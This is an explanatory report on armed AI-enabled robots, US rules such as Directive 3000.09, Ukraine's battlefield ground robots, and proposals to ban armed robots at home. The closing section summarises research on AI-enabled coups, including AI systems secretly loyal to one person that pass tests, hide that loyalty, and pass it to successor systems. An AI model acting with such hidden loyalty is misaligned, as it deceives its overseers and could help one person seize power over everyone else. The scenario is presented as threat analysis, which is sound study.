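# AI-powered military robots and proposals to ban their use at home

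## What a robot army is and which laws apply at home

A robot army is a force in which a few people command robots to do work that would otherwise need many soldiers. The robots may fly, roll or walk, and they may carry rifles, explosives, stun guns or only a camera. Armed forces are buying more of these robots, and some police departments and companies own them too. Supporters value them because they can go where a soldier or police officer would risk death. Opponents worry that a government or company could use them against people at home without needing many humans willing to take part, and some want laws against armed robots on a country's own territory. Understanding this dispute requires knowing how much of the work of shooting a robot can do by itself and which laws bind the people who send it.

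On 30 September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would put the services' separate drone efforts under one headquarters led by a four-star officer. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reported that the planners must send President Trump their choice of commander by 7 January 2027 and want a first working capability by 1 October 2027. They want large numbers of cheap systems. The new command needs authority from Congress, although the memo's two signatories wrote that, without legislation, the secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary." The command's stated mission is warfare, but the military could also use robots it buys for war within the United States, which raises the question of which laws apply at home.

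### One robot under three kinds of control

Take a four-legged robot the size of a large dog, with a rifle on its back, a camera and a radio link.

In the simplest arrangement, a soldier operates the robot remotely, watching its camera feed from two streets away, steering it, aiming at a person and pulling the trigger. The Department of Defense's policy document *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, defines a remotely operated platform as one under the active control of an operator who is not physically on it. The robot may keep its own balance and choose where to put its feet without counting as an autonomous weapon, because the classification depends on who selects the target. If the radio link fails, the robot cannot fire. Each robot also needs one trained person's full attention, so a thousand robots need roughly a thousand operators.

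With added software, the robot can find people in the camera picture, follow them and draw a box around anyone who seems to hold a weapon. The soldier taps a box to approve the target, and the robot aims and times the shot. Under the directive, this is a semi-autonomous weapon, meant to engage only the individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. The software may search for, track, identify, rank and home in on targets, as long as the operator chooses which ones to engage. A particular formation of enemy tanks, for example, is a specific group, but a model of tank is not. By that logic, the weapon is still semi-autonomous if the soldier approves "those four men behind the wall", but not if the soldier approves "anyone with a rifle on this block".

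Human Rights Watch (2023) also classes remotely operated armed drones as semi-autonomous, which fits the directive's wording because a human selects the target in both cases. But a person who only approves targets has less to do than a remote operator, so one person can run several robots, and the approval can become very quick. According to Small Wars Journal's *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (2026), The New Yorker reported that a user of Maven, the Pentagon's targeting software, needed four clicks to get from identifying a target to destroying it.

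In the last arrangement, the soldier switches the robot on, sets an area and a time limit, and turns to something else, and the software picks out a person and fires. This makes the robot an autonomous weapon system, which the directive defines as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. If a supervisor can stop the robot, the directive classes it as an "operator-supervised autonomous weapon system", which still counts as autonomous because it will shoot if the supervisor does nothing. The 2012 definition, which the Federation of American Scientists quoted when it appeared, used the phrase "a human operator", while the 2023 text has only "an operator". The missing word seems to make little difference, since the 2023 glossary defines an operator as a person.

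The same robot can work in all three ways, and switching between them may only require changing a software setting. A bystander could not tell which one was in use. The directive partly accounts for this by treating any weapon with both semi-autonomous and autonomous modes as an autonomous weapon for approval purposes.

Being armed and being autonomous are separate properties, so anyone drafting a ban has to decide which to prohibit. If a law banned only autonomous weapons, a city could still buy a hundred rifle-carrying robots as long as an officer aimed each one. A ban on armed robots would prevent that purchase but still allow a fleet of unarmed machines that follow people, block doorways and call in armed personnel. Limiting a ban to "lethal" weapons would leave out stun guns and pepper spray. Directive 3000.09 covers non-lethal force but excludes unarmed platforms.

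Imprecise terms make such gaps easy to miss. Just Security, an American law and policy journal, complained in July 2026 that writers routinely treat different classes of autonomy as the same. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the software that merges sensor data and selects targets should itself count as a weapon system, whatever drone or gun fires the shot. This argument has some force for domestic law too, because a ban that mentions only robots would not cover a program that picks targets for human gunmen.

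### The law of war and the law of policing

The legality of a shot depends on the setting, whether a human or a machine fires it. In an armed conflict, the law of war allows soldiers to attack enemy fighters because of their status, even when they are asleep or eating, without having to show that they were about to hurt someone. Soldiers may attack civilians only while those civilians are taking a direct part in the fighting. They may not shoot people who have surrendered or whose wounds have put them out of action, and they must call off an attack if they expect it to cause civilian harm that is excessive relative to the military gain.

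In policing, by contrast, an officer needs a reason to use deadly force against a particular person at that moment. Gang membership or a long criminal record is not such a reason. The 1990 United Nations Basic Principles on the Use of Force and Firearms permit intentional killing only when it is "strictly unavoidable in order to protect life". The Principles are not a treaty, but human rights bodies rely on them heavily. American courts apply a standard derived from the Fourth Amendment to the Constitution, which gives officers somewhat more room to use deadly force, for instance against a dangerous suspect who flees.

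This difference has practical consequences for an armed robot. On a battlefield, its software needs a description of a lawful target, such as a uniform or a type of vehicle. Even that is difficult, because soldiers surrender and civilians pick up rifles. On a city street, the software would have to predict whether a man is about to shoot and judge whether a shouted warning or ten minutes of waiting would resolve the situation. In much of the United States, a man can legally carry a rifle on his shoulder in public, but a program built for combat might well mark him as a target. One common justification for police shootings also weakens, because a suspect who fires at a robot endangers property, and deadly force in response requires a risk to someone other than the suspect.

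Any use of armed force between two states creates an armed conflict, but the threshold is higher inside one country, where sending in troops is not enough by itself. In 1995, the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia ruled in the case of Duško Tadić that an internal armed conflict requires "protracted armed violence" between a government and organised armed groups, or between such groups. Judges in later cases developed this into tests of intensity and organisation. They measure intensity by how long and how often the sides clash, which weapons they use, and how many people die or flee. To assess organisation, they look for a command structure, a supply of arms and the ability to plan operations. A 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions expressly excludes riots and "isolated and sporadic acts of violence".

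The American Civil War passes both tests. The Los Angeles riots of 1992 do not, because the rioters had no army or command, even though dozens of people died and thousands of troops patrolled the city. Invoking the Insurrection Act, the statutes that let a president use troops at home against rebellion or obstruction of the law, therefore changes who does the policing but not the standard for shooting. Even in a real civil war, policing standards still protect people outside the fighting, such as a crowd at a demonstration. The weakness of this arrangement is that the government whose forces are on the street first decides which law applies, and a court may review that decision only after someone is dead.

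### Directive 3000.09

The main American rules on autonomy in weapons are in Directive 3000.09, which the Department of Defense (the Pentagon) wrote for itself, rather than in a statute. Deputy Secretary Ashton Carter issued the first version in November 2012, and Deputy Secretary Kathleen Hicks approved a revision in January 2023. The department has also had the secondary name Department of War since September 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*.

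The directive's central requirement is that designers build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. The directive also explains how officials may approve weapons that fire without a human approving each shot, so the many readers who think it requires that step are mistaken. Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official who presented the revision, told reporters that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system" (Breaking Defense, 2023). *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) points out that the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" has lacked a clear definition.

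The Pentagon directive also requires a weapon to complete its attacks within a period and an area that match the commander's intentions, or else stop or ask for more input. Trained operators must be able to understand the controls and switch functions off. The services must test each system in realistic conditions against an enemy who tries to defeat it. These rules suggest that the human judgment can come well before the shot, when someone decides where to release the robot and for how long. Human Rights Watch called the directive an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security problems of such weapons.

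The strongest control is a senior review, in which three officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development: the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Before the weapon goes into use, the policy under secretary and the vice chairman must approve it again, along with the under secretary for acquisition. They check, among other things, that the design accounts for risks to people who are not targets and that lawyers have reviewed it. The directive exempts semi-autonomous weapons from this review. It also exempts certain defensive systems, such as those that shoot down incoming missiles, but only where the target is equipment.

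The four-legged robot needs no senior review if a soldier aims the rifle or approves each target. If it selects people by itself, it needs both rounds of approval, even if it carries a stun gun instead of a rifle. Officials must also review an approved weapon again when its mission, targets or operating environment changes substantially. A transfer from a foreign battlefield to an American city would seem to qualify. The new review would make the transfer harder, but the officials who could approve it all work for the same president.

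The directive has no clause on use at home, and its standards come from war. Operators must follow the law of war and their rules of engagement. The directive defines minimising failures as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while still meeting the objectives of the mission. Armies have to set such a level, but a police chief who announced one for mistaken shootings would soon lose the job.

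The directive is also only policy. Zaza Tsotniashvili, a professor at Caucasus International University in Tbilisi, told Small Wars Journal that the executive branch can reinterpret, waive or quietly revise such documents without asking Congress. The directive itself lets the deputy secretary of defense waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, an entry in a database of AI laws, records a provision on notification of such waivers. In October 2026 a congressional watchdog found that Pentagon weapons and projects with AI do not always closely follow the department's own AI guidelines, according to NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026).

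### The order to rewrite it

On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered a new version of Directive 3000.09. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the defense secretary 90 days, which ran out on 3 September, to update it and required a review every year after that. The memorandum generally aims to speed up the national security agencies' adoption of AI by "eliminating unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", though it also requires testing and systems that people can monitor and correct. It does not specify how much human judgment the new directive should require.

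A week later, Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator from Arizona, wrote to Hegseth to ask how the Pentagon would limit the risks of a revision that sped up fielding, shortened testing or limited the ability of commanders and operators to exercise judgment over the use of force (Gallego, 2026). His concern had some basis. In January, Liang reports, Hegseth had told the department to make its suppliers accept "any lawful use" of their AI models, which implied that earlier restraints could be reconsidered. But a periodic update is not suspicious in itself, and the Department of Defense gave its schedule for reissuing directives as one reason for the 2023 revision.

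It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the September deadline. Just Security still described the update as pending in late July, and by early December there were no public reports of either a new text or a missed deadline. The January 2023 version therefore remains the best available guide to the rules. The memorandum also called for a classified annex on sensitive matters, so the public record may stay incomplete.

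Parts of the memorandum bear directly on use at home. It forbids the national security agencies to use AI for unlawful surveillance or to censor free speech, and it makes commanders answerable for civil liberties. It also calls for AI systems that "respect the chain of command", which it defines as working towards "a lawful objective". These sensible commitments would count against a machine that acted on its own or obeyed an outsider, but they offer less protection against an unlawful order from the top. The memorandum does not specify who would judge such an order or whether the machine should refuse it, and under its closing provisions it creates no right that anyone can enforce in court.

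### Who might field armed robots at home

Directive 3000.09 binds only the Department of Defense. It covers the active-duty military and, when serving under the president, the National Guard, the part-time force that each state shares with the federal government. When a governor commands the Guard, state law applies instead, and the directive matters mainly because the Pentagon supplies most of the weapons. The Posse Comitatus Act, which forbids using the armed forces to enforce civilian law without express authority, applies to roughly the same forces as the directive.

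The directive does not cover police, companies or private persons. A company that puts an armed robot in its warehouse can use force only under much the same rules of self-defence and property as a householder. In *Katko v. Briney* (1971), the Supreme Court of Iowa applied those rules to a crude autonomous weapon. It upheld damages against a couple who had rigged a shotgun to the bedroom door of an empty farmhouse, where it shot a trespasser in the leg. The owners had no right to use a device to inflict force that they could not lawfully have used in person. A robot that fires on intruders in an empty building looks very similar, although a court would have to decide how much its better sensors matter.

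| Who fields the robot | Law on force against people at home | Does Directive 3000.09 apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Active-duty military | Constitution and policing standards; the law of war only in an armed conflict | Yes |
| National Guard | Under the president, as for active-duty troops; under a governor, the Constitution and state law | Yes under the president; otherwise mainly through weapons the Pentagon supplies |
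| Police | Constitution, state law and department policy | No |
| Companies | Criminal law, civil liability, and state rules on security guards and firearms | No, except for weapons they develop for the Pentagon |
| Private persons | Criminal law, civil liability and firearms law | No |

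## Ground robots in Ukraine and the first humanoid soldiers

Ukraine was the first country to use ground robots in war on a large scale, so its experience is the best available test of the military arguments about robot armies. Pilots now watch the front so closely with small armed drones that Washington Monthly (2026) described the old line of contact as a "kill zone" 20 miles wide, where anything they spot survives only a few minutes. Carrying water to a trench can be as dangerous as attacking one, and the army struggles to recruit soldiers for either job.

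### Supply, evacuation and mines

The robots mostly carry loads. In spring 2024 Ukrainian units began using motorised carts to take food, water and ammunition across the kill zone and bring back wounded and dead soldiers. By mid-2025 robots were also hauling timber for bunkers and laying and clearing mines. The usual load is 200 to 300 kilograms, according to *Machines instead of people* (2026), by Ukraine's Ministry of Defence.

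Ground robots completed 203,019 supply and evacuation missions between January and November 2026, according to ministry figures in UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine’s Robotic Army Is Growing Fast*. The monthly total rose from 7,511 in January to 31,769 in November, when robots averaged more than a thousand missions a day. The growth came partly from new users. The number of units with ground robots rose from 117 at the start of the year to 230 by about June, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine’s Robot Army Has Already Completed 50,000 Battlefield Missions This Year* (2026).

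These numbers are fairly reliable, because crews log each mission in DELTA, the army's battlefield software, and specialists from Brave1, a state defence-technology cluster, check the results. But logged missions also earn units points that they can spend on equipment, under a scheme called ePoints. Crews therefore have a motive to log every trip, and better logging may explain some of the rise. The totals exclude attacks and count carrying a crate of water the same as carrying a wounded man. In April President Volodymyr Zelensky said that 22,000 missions in three months meant that "lives were saved more than 22,000 times" (The Moscow Times, *Zelensky Says Kyiv Seized a Russian Position With Drones and Robots*, 2026). That overstates the number of lives saved, because it assumes that a soldier would have died on every trip.

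By the summer, Ukraine's Ministry of Defence had contracted for over 22,000 ground robots in 2026, nearly double the total for 2025. The overwhelming majority were for logistics, followed by engineering robots and then combat robots, according to the ministry's *Over 22,000 UGVs contracted since the start of 2026* (2026). Roman Tkachenko, co-founder of the manufacturer Tencore, which has delivered more than 4,000 robots, said in an interview that the army used "a very small number" of them in combat roles, though combat missions were growing every month (Rozouvan, 2026, *Ukraine's Tencore says UGVs used in “small numbers” in combat roles*). A Ukrainian forces representative told Janes (2026), a defence publication, that uncrewed aircraft carried out more than 70% of successfully launched assault missions and that ground robots made "a very small portion" of the lethal attacks. Ukraine expects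 to build more than 7 million aerial drones this year, compared with a goal of 50,000 ground robots.

Russia and Ukraine both now use thousands of ground robots, but counts of Russia's losses conflict. One Ukrainian tally lists more than 4,000 Russian ground robots hit in 2026 alone, while the General Staff's separate tally, which goes back to 2022, stood at 3,213 on 23 November (Vivdych, 2026, *Ukraine says it hit over 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026*). Part of the gap may be because a robot that is hit is not always lost.

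### The assault near Lyptsi

In December 2024 Ukraine's Khartiia Brigade, part of the National Guard, attacked a fortified Russian position near the village of Lyptsi, in the Kharkiv region, using only machines. Kyiv Independent's *Inside Ukraine's historic first all-drone assault on Russian positions* (2025) draws on interviews with the brigade's officers. In UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine’s First Robot-Only Assault*, two of the men who planned the attack describe their work. Boyer (2025) analyses the attack for the US Army in *Ukraine’s Uncrewed Air and Ground Systems Teaming Marks a Watershed Moment*. The accounts differ on several points, and most of their information originally comes from the brigade.

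The planners spent much of their effort on the terrain, because a crater that a soldier would step around can stop a robot. They mapped exact routes from high-resolution images and updated them almost daily, since one rainstorm could make a route impassable. They rehearsed the attack three times and moved the robots to their starting points 48 hours ahead.

The Kyiv Independent reported that around 30 drones took part, while Boyer counted more than 50 and the planners would say only "several dozen". Large reconnaissance aircraft watched the battlefield. Heavier multirotor aircraft dropped munitions, alongside small first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot steers through an onboard camera. One of these carried an assault rifle. On the ground, the brigade used at least one robot with a machine-gun turret and several robots built to drive into a target and explode. Boyer cites reports of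 a Droid TW with a .50-calibre machine gun and a Ratel S carrying anti-tank mines, but the types remain unconfirmed.

Each machine had its own pilot. The pilots sat in different places, watched a shared video feed and stayed in contact. No software coordinated the machines as a swarm. Boyer's analysis, however, mentions operators in charge of several machines and AI that helped with targeting and the last stretch of navigation, though not which machines used that AI in the attack. Fewer than 100 soldiers took part, including planners and support staff. If the lower count of machines is right, the brigade needed up to three people for each one.

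The attack lasted an hour or two. The gun turret fired on the position, and an explosive robot reached its target among the trees. The blast wrecked fortifications and cleared enough forest for Ukrainian aircraft to see the whole position. The Russians sounded panicked in intercepted radio traffic. They fired mortars and small arms at the robots and sent several FPV drones after them, but neither these attacks nor Russian jamming stopped the robots.

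Mud did more damage to the robots than Russian forces did. One ground robot got stuck, and the turret robot bogged down on its way back. Boyer lists two machines as lost, although a planner told the Kyiv Independent that the brigade later recovered a stuck robot.

The machines spared Ukrainian infantry the most dangerous part of the assault, but the infantry still had to occupy the position. They moved in immediately afterwards and still held it in February 2025.

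### Later attacks

Ukraine has since announced similar firsts. In July 2025 the 3rd Assault Brigade struck a Russian dugout in the Kharkiv region with FPV drones and explosive robots. The surviving Russians surrendered when another robot approached (Ukrainska Pravda, *Ground robots of Ukraine's 3rd Assault Brigade force Russian troops to surrender*, 2025). Neighbouring units had already failed twice to take the position, so this attack allows a better comparison between robots and infantry than Lyptsi does, although damage from the earlier assaults may have helped the robots.

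In April 2026 Zelensky announced that uncrewed machines had taken an enemy position by themselves "for the first time in the history of this war". He did not give the position's location or size. Experts told The Moscow Times that the statement was mainly public relations. One of them, Ivan Stupak, a former Ukrainian security service officer, thought the position was probably small and secondary but the shift in warfare could still be significant.

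The largest robot attack so far seems to have failed. In November 2026, Russian channels on the messaging service Telegram described 28 armed ground robots advancing near Lyman, in the Donetsk region. Two carried automatic grenade launchers, 18 carried a pair of anti-tank launchers each, and eight were explosive robots, according to Defense Express' *Russian Sources Report Large-Scale Ukrainian Ground Robotic Assault Near Lyman*. The Russians, who have an obvious interest in claiming success, said they had repelled the attack. Axe (2026), in *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers*, also concluded that Russian drones had won, but argued that the defeat would matter little to a country building tens of thousands of ground robots. The robots probably no longer surprised the Russians as they had at Lyptsi.

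Robots have done better at defending positions than at attacking them. In late 2025 a robotic cart with a Browning machine gun held a position for 45 days, with its operators in a shelter two and a half miles back. It needed maintenance and reloading every 48 hours, according to the Atlantic Council's *Ukraine’s robot army will be crucial in 2026*. A defending robot can stay put, so it avoids most of the mud and craters that stop an attacking one. However, this account covers only one robot on one stretch of front, and it came from the Ukrainian side.

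### Who does the steering

Human operators control most of these machines remotely. RAND's *Robots Just Captured a Russian Position in Ukraine* (2026) explains that they therefore need a constant link to the robot. Jamming, weather and hills can interrupt a radio link. A fibre-optic cable is immune to jamming, but it limits the robot's range, and a blast or rough ground can cut it. Many Ukrainian robots now use Starlink, the satellite internet service, which largely removes the limit on distance.

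A Washington Monthly reporter watched one such mission in the summer of 2026. Three explosive robots, each about three feet long and two feet tall, set out around midnight for a Russian bunker some 50 kilometres from the command centre. Each robot had its own operator with a joystick, and a commander and a navigator completed the team of five. Five hours later, when the robots were a few kilometres from the bunker, a single Russian aerial drone destroyed two of them, and the explosion wrecked the third. Nobody was hurt. The unit says that 75% of the robots it sends into the kill zone complete their missions.

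Autonomy is advancing fastest in driving. In November 2026, a robot belonging to a Ukrainian National Guard regiment drove almost 20 kilometres with no one steering, Mukhina (2026) reported in *Ukrainian troops scan the route with a laser, build a 3D map*. Soldiers had scanned the route beforehand, and during the trip the crew could watch for mines and Russian drones instead of holding a joystick. This is progress since April, when RAND described autonomous driving as a massive challenge. But someone still has to make the map and keep it current, because shellfire changes the route.

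CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* reports that Ukrainian companies also sell small AI modules that recognise targets, some of them for gun turrets on ground robots. According to RAND, ground robots mostly use such software to highlight enemy positions for an operator. Robots used this way do not meet the Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon, and no ground robot in the attacks described above is known to have chosen its own target. The deputy commander of the unit that Washington Monthly visited said that "only a man can pull the trigger", although other soldiers there expected that robots would find targets for themselves.

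Ukraine has many ground robots but not yet a robot army, because each machine still needs its own human driver. Self-driving could change that quickly by letting one operator control several machines.

### Phantom, Alex and the Chinese programme

Robots on wheels or tracks cannot climb a ladder or a high wall, and RAND notes that robots still cannot climb, jump or wade as well as infantry can. Companies that build humanoids, robots with two legs and two arms, hope to close that gap.

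Foundation, a San Francisco company backed by the president's son Eric Trump, makes a black humanoid called the Phantom MK1. Tangermann (2026), in *These Robot Soldiers Are Getting Downright Terrifying*, described a $24 million Pentagon contract to develop humanoid soldiers. Parakilas (2026), in *Could humanoid robots replace soldiers on the battlefield?*, gave the same sum but described it more modestly, as research contracts to pilot the company's technology with the US military. Foundation had built about ten robots by September 2026 and placed some with the Air Force. Two have reportedly been tested in Ukraine, and Sankaet Pathak, the chief executive, says the company's robots helped move large objects there.

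In July Foundation forecast that humanoids might become weapons by 2027, according to Euronews' *When could humanoid robots go to war?* (2026). Tangermann saw no sign that the Phantom would soon hold a gun or run into fire on its own. The forecast could come true in a narrow sense, since an engineer can fix a gun to almost any machine and film it firing. In September Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukraine's former defence minister, set a somewhat harder test when he challenged developers to achieve a "confirmed battlefield result using a humanoid robot" within six months, or by about March 2027.

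The US Army is still exploring humanoid robots. Its xTechHumanoid competition drew 103 proposals, and on 29 September the Army announced five winners. Most were components, including two power systems, fingertip sensors and software. The only complete robot in TechSpot's *US Army backs humanoid robot with ballistic protection for future battlefield missions* (2026) is Alex, from the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition. Alex has 29 joints and some protection against bullets, and combines AI with human control. Terrill (2026), in *US Army competition explores military uses for humanoid robots*, judged mass production to be a long way off. The Pentagon committed more than $115 million to ground robot programmes of all kinds in 2026, according to UNITED24 Media's *US Military Invests $115 Million in Ground Robots*.

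China's armed forces are working on the same idea. Two days after a humanoid sports contest in Beijing in August 2026, PLA Daily, the official military newspaper, urged researchers to move technology faster from laboratories to training grounds for robotic "combatants". Reuters reviewed more than 100 Chinese documents, including procurement notices, patents and academic studies, and concluded that the defence establishment was speeding up humanoid research and planning for eventual use in war (*From dance floor to war*, The Star, 2026). Some scenarios put humanoids in an urban assault force or sent them behind enemy lines. The documents are evidence of serious interest, but not of units ready to fight.

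Wheeled and tracked robots are still better than humanoids at the work ground robots do in Ukraine. The Phantom, a humanoid, can carry up to 80 pounds (36 kilograms), while a Ukrainian supply robot carries five to eight times as much. One Termit, a tracked robot, made 18 trips in a month and spent 88.5 hours on the move, according to the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank. No humanoid has a comparable record at the front. A humanoid also needs power to stay upright, unlike a parked cart. At the height of a man, it is easier to see and hit than a two-foot-tall explosive robot that can hide in long grass, and damage to one knee may be enough to bring it down.

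Parakilas expects wheeled robots to stay cheaper as well, because they are mechanically simpler. Prices are hard to compare properly while the only humanoids are about ten prototypes. Dividing Foundation's $24 million by ten would give a misleading price per robot, because the money pays for research.

Humanoids compare better indoors, where stairs, door handles and narrow corridors suit a body shaped like ours. Pathak gives the example of sending humanoids into a building to reach a target instead of bombing it. Much police work also happens inside buildings, so humanoids may matter in cities sooner than in trenches.

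### Fewer casualties and too few recruits

The strongest argument for fielding robots is that machines are lost instead of people. The evidence from Ukraine supports it well, even if the official claims are heavily discounted. Crews have sent robots on about 200,000 trips through areas where drones attack anything that moves. If only one trip in a hundred would have killed or wounded a soldier, the robots have prevented about 2,000 casualties in eleven months.

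The main objection is that leaders start wars more readily when their own soldiers are not at risk. Some American evidence supports this. The War Powers Resolution of 1973 requires a president to end "hostilities" after 60 days unless Congress approves them. In 2011 the Obama administration told Congress that the air campaign over Libya did not count as hostilities, partly because American forces faced little risk of casualties. A robot army would allow a president to make the same argument about a ground war.

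Defenders of robots can reply that losing a machine gives a government less reason to escalate. When Iran shot down an American surveillance drone in 2019, President Trump called off a retaliatory strike, saying that an estimated 150 deaths would be disproportionate to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. Both effects seem real, but the war in Ukraine cannot show which is larger, because Ukraine did not choose to fight. Russia's conduct suggests a limit to the objection, since it has continued the invasion despite an estimated 1.5 million dead and wounded, a figure cited by Washington Monthly. Casualties restrain governments that answer to voters, so robots would reduce the restraint on those governments the most.

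The evidence that robots can ease the shortage of recruits is weaker. Brigadier General Andriy Biletskyi, whose corps has pioneered ground robots, estimated that units using them actively could cut their need for front-line infantry by up to 30% by the end of 2026 and perhaps by 80% later. But soldiers are still needed to operate the robots, and RAND concluded that remotely operated robots do not drastically reduce the total number of people an army needs. The operation at Lyptsi used more people than robots. The Ministry of Defence also lists trained operators among its needs.

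Robots widen the pool of people who can fight. One of the three operators on the failed bunker mission was a double amputee, and the brigade encourages wounded veterans to return as drone operators. If better software lets one such person run ten robots, armies will need far fewer people to do the same work. That would also help anyone planning a coup, since they would have fewer soldiers to persuade.

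### Deterring a rival

Pathak has argued that if the US military had 100,000 working robots to show off, "it would, by and large, end a lot of wars before they start." As an executive who sells the robots, he is not a neutral judge, but people have made the same argument for other weapons, reasoning that a rival that expects to lose will not attack. The Chinese research suggests that at least one rival will build humanoids whatever the United States does.

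But the rival can build its own robots, and each side may then feel less safe than before. Yury Fedorov, a Russian military expert, told The Moscow Times that Russia would probably try to copy Ukraine's systems and that Russia's strength was scaling up mass production. Ukraine has since counted thousands of Russian ground robots, which fits that prediction. Supporters of fielding robots would answer that Ukraine would be worse off without its own, which is surely right for a country already under attack. But Ukraine built its ground robot force after the invasion, so its case does not show that robots would have prevented the attack.

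Deterrence is also an argument for owning robots that can fight abroad. A law against using them at home would leave that deterrent intact, unless it also restricted what the army could buy.

### Panic, revenge and mistaken targets

Soldiers sometimes commit crimes because they are frightened or angry. When the US Army surveyed soldiers and Marines in Iraq in 2006, about one in ten said they had mistreated civilians or needlessly damaged their property, and those with high levels of anger were more likely to have done so. Ronald Arkin, an American roboticist, has argued for years that a machine with no instinct for self-preservation could hold its fire where a scared soldier would shoot.

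This argument applies to robots that decide for themselves. A remotely operated robot offers only half of the benefit, because its operator is safe and has less cause to panic but can still be cruel. Russian drone operators were in no danger from the people they killed in Ukraine's Kherson region, but in May 2025 a United Nations commission of inquiry concluded that they had deliberately attacked civilians there and classed the killings as crimes against humanity.

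Software that makes the decision itself could also pick the wrong person. According to Washington Monthly, the Russians who surrendered in July 2025 held up a hand-printed cardboard sign from their dugout. Ukrainian operators saw it on camera, stopped attacking and watched the men walk out. A program that recognised only uniforms and rifles might have kept firing, which would have been a war crime if a soldier had done it knowingly. Software may learn to read such signs, and people misread scenes too. In August 2021 an American drone crew and their commanders followed an aid worker's car around Kabul for hours, mistook the driver for a terrorist, and killed ten civilians, seven of them children. A fair comparison would need error rates for both people and software, but Ukraine has so far published none for a ground robot that selects targets alone.

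The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in 2007 that no one can fairly be held responsible when an autonomous weapon kills the wrong person, because the programmer did not choose the target, the commander could not predict the choice, and punishing a machine makes no sense. The usual reply is that the commander who released the weapon remains responsible, as with a missile or a minefield. This reply works less well if the commander did not know roughly what the robot would do. It also assumes that armies punish people when responsibility is clear, but the Pentagon disciplined no one after the Kabul strike, in which people made every decision.

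### Jamming and hacking

An enemy who cannot destroy a robot may be able to cut off its communications or take control of it. The war in Ukraine has produced plenty of evidence about jamming but much less public evidence about hacking. The Lyptsi planners avoided losses to jamming by preparing carefully, and Starlink has helped since, but it makes Ukrainian units dependent on one company's network. When that network failed worldwide for about two and a half hours in July 2025, they lost it along the whole front. By 2009, insurgents in Iraq were capturing video from American Predator drones with software that cost $26. Taking control of a robot is much harder than watching its video, but the consequences grow with the size of the fleet, because one flaw in shared software could affect every machine at once, and a human army has no equivalent weakness.

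An autonomous robot can keep operating when jamming cuts its radio link, but nobody can then call it back, even if the crew spots a child in its path or the enemy has tampered with its software. Commanders under heavy jamming will feel strong pressure to accept that risk. Jamming is the best military reason for letting a robot fire by itself, but it mostly does not apply to police at home, because few suspects can jam a radio link across a whole district and an officer can usually stand within sight of the robot.

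## How an army of robots could make a coup easier

A leader who wants to take power illegally needs many people's help. Soldiers have to surround parliament, police officers have to arrest the opposition, and officials have to keep the government running afterwards. Any of them can refuse, stall or warn a journalist. The main argument against robot armies at home is that machines could do this work for a leader whom too few people would follow. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, makes this argument most fully. Forethought is a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI.

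The report covers military coups, in which officers overthrow the government, and executive coups, in which a head of state takes power legally and then removes the courts, the legislature and other checks, sometimes over many years. In AXRP's interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson said that military coups are very rare in mature democracies but that executive coups are a less remote possibility. He gave Venezuela as an example of a healthy democracy that became authoritarian this way. For a country like the United States, the main worry is therefore an elected president, who already commands the armed forces.

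### From soldiers to robots

Suppose a president loses an election and orders the army to close Congress. A general has to pass the order on, drivers have to take soldiers to the building, and the soldiers have to turn away people they may have voted for. If enough of them refuse, the order fails. Afterwards, the president also needs tax collectors, engineers and shop workers to cooperate. Davidson mentions military rulers in Ghana who handed power back because so much of society was unhappy with them.

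If autonomous robots replaced soldiers, a president's orders would go to software, and how the robots responded would depend on how its designers trained it. A president has to earn soldiers' loyalty and can lose it, but designers could build robots that always carry out one person's instructions. If software also replaced officials and workers, strikes and civil disobedience would lose much of their force.

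The leader could stage a coup after automating only part of the army. Forethought cites the 60 troops who deposed the president of Dahomey, now Benin, in 1967, and the ten soldiers who carried out the 1981 coup in Ghana. Such small groups can win when the rest of the army stands aside. Davidson thinks it would be enough for 10% of the machines to obey the plotter during a constitutional crisis while the other 90% did nothing.

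Human soldiers have carried out coups too. Forethought counts more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010. In a country where the generals are the main threat to an elected government, robots that reliably obeyed the law could make a coup harder. The argument against robots is strongest in countries whose soldiers are unlikely to support a coup, because those countries would lose the most by replacing them.

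### Three ways to control the machines

The most straightforward of the three risk factors Forethought names is open loyalty to the leader of an institution. A head of state is usually commander-in-chief, so demanding that military robots obey their orders sounds legitimate. Davidson says that programming robots this way might be entirely legal under current American law. Rivalry with another country could speed up the decision, and so could a war or a pandemic, when parliaments and newspapers look less closely at what the government buys.

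An AI system with a secret loyalty has been built to covertly serve one person or group. It behaves normally in tests and daily work but advances their interests when it matters. Forethought thinks the person most likely to arrange this is the head of a leading AI company. In its scenario, the company has already replaced its researchers with obedient AI systems. The chief executive tells those systems to make the next generation secretly loyal, that generation does the same to its successors, and eventually one of them designs software for military robots. The army might inspect the robots thoroughly and still find nothing, because the tampering happened years earlier in another organisation.

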